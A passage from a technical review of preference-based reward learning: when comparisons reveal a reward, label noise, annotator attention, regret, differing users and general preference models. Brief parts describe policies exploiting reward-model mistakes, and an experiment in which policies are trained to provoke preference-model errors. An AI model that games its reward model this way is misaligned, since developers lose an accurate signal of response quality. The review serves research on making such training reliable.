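### Evidence that would settle the dispute

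An experiment to separate the explanations would need reward models with the same held-out error but different coverage of the responses that training produces. Researchers would train a policy against each reward model until all the policies were equally far from the starting model, then ask people to judge the results. If the policies were about equally good, held-out error would be an adequate target. If the reward models with better coverage produced clearly better policies, the critics would be right that developers should use labels to improve coverage as well as to lower the average error.

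They would also need to measure the reward model's errors on the policy's own responses as training proceeds. Raychev and colleagues could not reconstruct these errors from their records. The result could be compared with Tang and colleagues' bound. With a training error of 0.1 and a coefficient of 3, an average overestimate near 0.3 would mean the policy had moved almost entirely towards the reward model's mistakes, while one near zero would mean the mistakes were largely unrelated to how the policy changed.

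Since people cannot report rewards directly, a developer can check the reward model by asking them to compare responses from the trained policy with responses from the starting model. Suppose the reward model predicts that the trained policy will win 80% of these comparisons, but people choose it 65% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the reward difference is similar across pairs, the reward model overstates the improvement in reward by about 0.77. Four hundred comparisons would measure the human win rate with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and that is few enough to repeat the check several times during training.

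## Whether comparisons reveal the reward in the first place

Most of the guarantees so far assume that a hidden reward exists and that annotators choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Real choices might not come from any reward, or they might depend on something other than the reward the developer has in mind. In either case, an estimator that is consistent under the formula converges to the wrong answer, and whether more labels would help depends on why the formula failed.

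### When a reward can fit the labels

Write $P(a,a'\mid x)$ for the share of labels on prompt $x$ in which $a$ beat $a'$. Pukdee and colleagues prove that some reward fits the data exactly if and only if

$$\frac{P(a,a'\mid x)}{P(a',a\mid x)}=\frac{h(x,a)}{h(x,a')}$$

for some positive function $h$ and every pair that annotators compared. The reward is then $\log h$. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an equivalent test for a finite list of responses. The logarithm of the ratio on the left is the log-odds of the comparison, and the log-odds must add up to zero around every cycle of responses. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, the log-odds are 1 and 2, so A must beat C with log-odds of 3, or 95% of the time.

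Pukdee and colleagues warn that data may fail this condition if people produce each preferred response by editing the rejected one. Suppose editors shorten a rambling answer, add caveats to a short one, and add detail to a caveated one until it rambles again. If each edited version wins 90% of the time, the log-odds are 2.2 at each step and total 6.6 around the cycle. Reward differences around a cycle must sum to zero, so no reward fits. Editing causes this problem only when it creates a cycle. If each draft is compared only with its own edit, some set of rewards can match any win rates, but the data then connect each response to only one other.

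Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether winning and losing responses are statistically independent given the prompt. Independence guarantees that a reward fits the comparisons, and a developer can ensure it by using one model to write the winners and another to write the losers. But dependence is weak evidence of a problem. Even if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly on randomly sampled pairs, winners and losers are dependent, because when a poor response wins, it has usually beaten another poor one.

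When no reward fits the preferences exactly, training finds the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected training loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. In the editing example, if all three pairs are equally common, the closest model gives every version the same reward. It predicts a probability of 50% where the true probability is 90%, and more labels would only bring the estimate closer to 50%.

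Their simulation with 16 items shows the same effect. They altered a set of preferences so that no reward fitted it but the closest reward stayed the same, then trained on samples from both the original and altered sets.

| Comparisons | Reward error, valid data | Reward error, altered data | Probability error, valid data (points) | Probability error, altered data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
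| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The probability error on the altered data was still falling at the largest sample, so the experiment did not show how low it would go. Most of the 6.6-point error would probably remain with more data, though. On the valid data, a reward error of 0.1 corresponded to a probability error of about 2.8 points, so a reward error of 0.073 would account for only about 2 points.

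### Random mistakes

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies two kinds of label noise. In the first, each correct label flips with probability $\epsilon$. In the second, annotators prefer the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward and a larger $\omega$ makes their choices more random.

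The second kind is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, because the labels follow it exactly for the true reward divided by $\omega$. A developer who trains on the fitted reward with penalty $\beta$ therefore gets the optimal policy for the true reward with penalty $\omega\beta$. The developer can't learn $\omega$ from any number of comparisons, but can compensate by tuning $\beta$.

Random flips violate the requirement that log-odds add across pairs. Suppose three responses have rewards spaced 2 apart, and annotators follow the formula except that they flip 10% of their labels at random. The log-odds are then 1.42 for each neighbouring pair and 2.05 for the outer pair, but a reward would require 2.83 for the outer pair, the sum of the two neighbouring values. A learner that knew the flip rate could replace $\sigma(\Delta)$ with $0.1+0.8\,\sigma(\Delta)$ in the loss, and would then recover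 the reward given enough labels.

Im and Li prove a guarantee without any such correction, but for an easier task. Every prompt is one of two types, and there are two possible one-token responses, one correct for each type. The feature vectors of each type have length 1 and cluster around a central direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the counterpart of a normal distribution on a sphere. Training takes a limited number of gradient steps with DPO or a related loss. Let $\gamma$ now measure how tightly the features cluster. If the two directions are far enough apart and, for $n$ labels,

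$$\epsilon\ \le\ \frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\right),$$

then with high probability the trained policy ranks at most a fraction $c\,\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\big)$ of new pairs wrongly, where $c$ is a constant.

With $d=4096$ and $\gamma=0.25$, the exponential is about $10^{-10}$. With $d=512$ and $\gamma=0.125$, it is 0.47, which is hardly better than guessing. The tolerable flip rate approaches one half as $n$ grows because random mistakes cancel out. The remaining signal is proportional to $1-2\epsilon$, and the number of labels needed grows like $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. A 40% flip rate therefore requires 16 times as many labels as a 10% flip rate.

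They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements from Anthropic's persona datasets, flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates on statements about making acausal trades, whose two classes have well-separated features, than on statements about removing safety precautions, whose classes are closer together. An instruction-tuned version separated the classes more widely in both sets and was more robust. These experiments measure how well a policy distinguishes right from wrong answers, not the quality of the text it writes.

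The theorem cannot hold with the average flip rate if the mistakes are concentrated, although Im and Li expect it to hold when some labels are more error-prone than others. Suppose two types of prompt are equally common, and annotators give the wrong answer 60% of the time on the first and never on the second. The average flip rate is 30%, well below one half, but most labels on the first type are wrong. If the two types have unrelated features, the policy learns the wrong answer for the first type, and collecting more such labels makes this more certain.

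### Differences that annotators miss

Annotators' mistakes are likely to be concentrated in comparisons where the important difference between two responses is hard to see, such as a subtle factual error in fluent text. Xing models this by writing the log-odds of a comparison as $\eta+b\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the reward difference that careful deliberation would find, $b$ is the attention the annotator gives it, and $\eta$ is a bias, such as one towards the longer response. An even split among annotators can then mean that the two responses are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference.

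If $b$ is the same for every pair and there is no bias, the fitted reward is the true one multiplied by $b$. Unequal attention can reverse the ranking. In one version of Xing's example, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is correct for every pair. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks B above A, scoring them 1.11 and 0.98 with C set to zero, because B's large majority over C raises B's score too much.

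The order would be correct, with A on top, if annotators compared A with B more than about 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs. But a developer would have to know which comparisons deserved the extra weight, and could not learn this from the labels. Xing proves that if attention and bias can vary freely between pairs, any rewards are compatible with a given set of win rates.

Even when attention is known, a low level means that many more labels are needed. If two responses differ in reward by 1, any method needs at least 4 labels when $b=1$, and at least 324 when $b=0.1$, to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. Giving annotators more time or fact-checking tools to help them see the difference would therefore be far more effective than asking more people the same question.

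Xing also looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the weighted variation in the log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average ($p=0.008$). Counting ties as half a win for each side raised the p-value to 0.06.

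This is evidence against giving each language model a single score across all prompts, but much weaker evidence against a reward for individual responses. Even if voters follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly on every prompt, their choices averaged over prompts generally don't follow it. The misfit was also small, at about 0.0013 bits per vote after a rough correction for noise.

### Reward or regret

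For agents that act over many steps, people may be comparing a different quantity altogether. The usual model adds up the rewards in each of two trajectory segments and applies the logistic formula to the difference. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022) that people judge segments by regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. In a deterministic environment, the regret of a segment from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is

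$$V^*(s)-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s')\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that an optimal agent would collect from that point on.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches an exit 5 steps away. In one segment it takes 3 steps towards the exit, and in another it takes 3 steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each equally often. The regrets are 0 and 6, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first segment 99.8% of the time.

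The choice of model also determines whether the reward can be identified from comparisons. Under the usual model, in which people judge by summed reward, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length. But a robot that gains 1 point per step, instead of losing 1, should avoid the exit for as long as possible, and no number of such comparisons could distinguish the two rewards. If people judge by regret, their choices reveal whether reaching the exit is good. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that noiseless regret-based preferences determine the optimal policies, and give several settings in which preferences based on summed reward do not.

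The researchers tested the two models on human choices. Crowdworkers learned the rules and scoring of a grid-world game in which a vehicle makes deliveries, then chose between pairs of short segments. Because the researchers knew the true scores, they could calculate each model's predictions. The regret model predicted the choices better, and rewards fitted under it led to better policies. The game was simple enough for people to see the best route, but in a long, unfamiliar task they may have little idea what an optimal agent would do. The regret model is also harder to fit, because the learner must estimate $V^*$ for each candidate reward.

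The dispute does not affect theorems that treat a whole response as one action. The regret of a response is the reward of the best response to that prompt minus its own reward, and the first term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The same is true of complete trajectories from the same starting point in a deterministic environment. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by asking people to compare complete attempts, of any length, instead of fragments.

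### People who want different things

A single reward also cannot represent people who disagree. If half of annotators strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, the pooled labels look like indifference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a model that takes a few of a new person's comparisons as input and predicts that person's other choices without retraining. In the paper's setup, each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own parameter $\theta$.

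Their impossibility theorem, from May 2026, is about one layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism in a transformer. Let $z_j$ be the feature difference in the person's $j$-th comparison and $y_j=\pm1$ the label. The layer predicts the log-odds of a new comparison $z$ as

$$\hat m^\top Uz,\qquad \hat m=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M y_jz_j,$$

where training fixes the matrix $U$. As the number of comparisons $M$ grows, $\hat m$ approaches $m(\theta)=\mathbb E[\tanh(z^\top\theta/2)\,z]$. Correct predictions for everyone would require $U^\top m(\theta)=\theta$ for every $\theta$. The left side levels off as preferences become stronger and the right side does not, so no fixed matrix can do this.

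With one feature and differences of $\pm1$, for example, $m$ is 0.46 for a person with $\theta=1$ and 0.96 for a person with $\theta=4$. If $U$ is correct for the first person, the layer predicts that the second will choose their favoured response 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%. Collecting more comparisons from the second person doesn't remove this error. With several features, the layer can also get the direction of a preference wrong.

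Sun and colleagues' theorem does not establish their conclusion that adaptation from binary labels is impossible even with expressive architectures and unlimited data. In the example, applying the inverse function, $2\tanh^{-1}(0.96)$, recovers $\theta\approx4$. More generally, $m(\theta)$ is the gradient of a strictly convex function whenever the comparisons cover every direction, so different values of $\theta$ always produce different values of $m$. Fitting a new person's parameter by maximum likelihood would therefore work, given enough labels from that person. The solution is to use the labels better, but this could take more comparisons than a user is willing to make.

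They propose recording how long people take to answer. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence accumulates at a rate equal to the reward difference until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when they have a strong preference. The average label divided by the average response time then equals twice the reward difference. This ratio is linear in $\theta$, and the attention layer can use it. Computing the averages requires several people with the same preferences to answer each question.

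Response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69% to 88% on simulated people unlike those in training. Accuracy also rose from 63% to 71% on real choices between risky combinations of foods, with 16 example comparisons from people held out of training. GPT-2 is far more expressive than the layer in the theorem, so its lower accuracy without response times may be due to training on too narrow a range of people.

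Xing found that response times contain additional information. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, a single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, and the response time carried 0.035 bits. Xing suggests that response times could distinguish near-ties from differences that annotators fail to notice. But in the decision model that Sun and colleagues use, evidence accumulates slowly in both cases, so both would produce slow and evenly split choices.

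### Hidden circumstances

The reward may also depend on information the learner doesn't have. Two users may type "OK, thanks", one because the answer helped and the other because they have given up. A reward model that uses only the last message has to give both the same score, however many labels it is trained on. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (June 2026), Zolnouri and Cayci have the learner infer the hidden state from the whole history. The learner first estimates how hidden states change and what observations they produce. It then uses this model to calculate the probability of each state at every step, and averages the reward features weighted by those probabilities.

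An imperfect model gives the wrong probabilities and therefore the wrong features. Assuming that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the correct features, Zolnouri and Cayci prove a bound of the form

$$\text{reward error}\ \lesssim\ \frac1\rho\sqrt{\frac dn}\ +\ C\sqrt{\varepsilon_b},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\rho$ is the same slope factor as in Zhu and colleagues' bound, and $\varepsilon_b$ limits the average error in the state probabilities. The constant $C$ depends on the length of the trajectories and the reward range. More comparisons shrink the first term but not the second. Dividing $\varepsilon_b$ by four would halve the second term, and the data for this are trajectories without labels. A developer who has reached the floor should therefore collect more recordings of interactions instead of more human judgements.

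The guarantee needs strong conditions. Errors in the state probabilities must die out over time, which Zolnouri and Cayci ensure by requiring that different states lead to similar futures. If any two states share at least half of their observation probabilities, they must also share more than 60% of their next-state probabilities. The limit on $\varepsilon_b$ can also be very loose. The error can never exceed 1, but with 100-step trajectories, 10,000 comparisons, 99% confidence and a moderate rate of forgetting (errors halve at each step), the limit is 0.97 even if the learned model is perfect. The result is more useful for separating the two sources of error than for the numbers it gives.

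### Modelling preferences without a reward

A general preference model does not assume that a reward exists. It takes a prompt and two responses and directly predicts the probability that people prefer the first, so it can represent cyclic preferences. The learner then looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy, as in the game that Wu and colleagues analyse.

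In the editing example, suppose the reference policy gives the rambling version 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward, so training on it leaves the policy unchanged, even though people would prefer the short version to that policy's responses 78% of the time. With a general preference model and no penalty, the learner would give each version a third of the time, and no alternative could beat its responses in more than half of comparisons. Replacing the reward model therefore fixes a problem that collecting more labels could not.

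The drawback is that the learner has more to estimate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, October 2026) argues that this leaves more errors for a policy to exploit. The paper considers one prompt with $K$ responses and $n$ labels on every pair, where the true probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ is $\tfrac12+r_i-r_j$. A general model estimates each pair from its own $n$ labels. A reward model estimates $r_i$ from all the comparisons that involve response $i$. The paper's bound on the largest error is greater for the general model by a factor of order $\sqrt K$. With 100 responses, 100 labels per pair and 99% confidence, the bound is 0.26 for the general model and 0.044 for the reward model.

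Different upper bounds do not prove that the actual errors differ, but the errors do differ in this example. When preferences are close to even, the standard error for a pair is 5 percentage points with separate estimates and 0.7 points with a reward. However, the example favours the reward model because it assumes that a reward generated the preferences. It also uses a general model that estimates each pair separately, whereas a neural preference model shares features across pairs.

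The better choice thus depends on how large the cycles are relative to the sampling error. In the editing example, a general model would have a standard error of 3 points with 100 labels per pair, while the reward model would be wrong by 40 points on every pair. For the Chatbot Arena votes, the reward model is the better choice, even though the votes are inconsistent with a single score per model. Estimating all 74 win rates separately requires 43 more free parameters than fitting scores. By Xing's figures, the extra sampling error would outweigh the misfit with fewer than about 320 votes per pair, and the data contain about 200.

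Formenti and colleagues also trained language models to find errors in general preference models. They fitted five such models to different parts of UltraFeedback, with another language model supplying the labels. On held-out comparisons, the five models' average prediction was wrong 24% of the time, rising to 41% on the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed most. Formenti and colleagues then trained two policies against each other. The first learned to write responses that keep disagreement among the five models low, and the second learned to answer each response with an alternative that maximises disagreement. Training raised the share of generated comparisons that the models both disagreed on strongly and got wrong from 4.4% to 9.6%. The experiment did not include reward models, so it does not test whether general preference models are easier to exploit. The results suggest which comparisons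 to send to annotators next, but Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether retraining on them makes the preference models more reliable.
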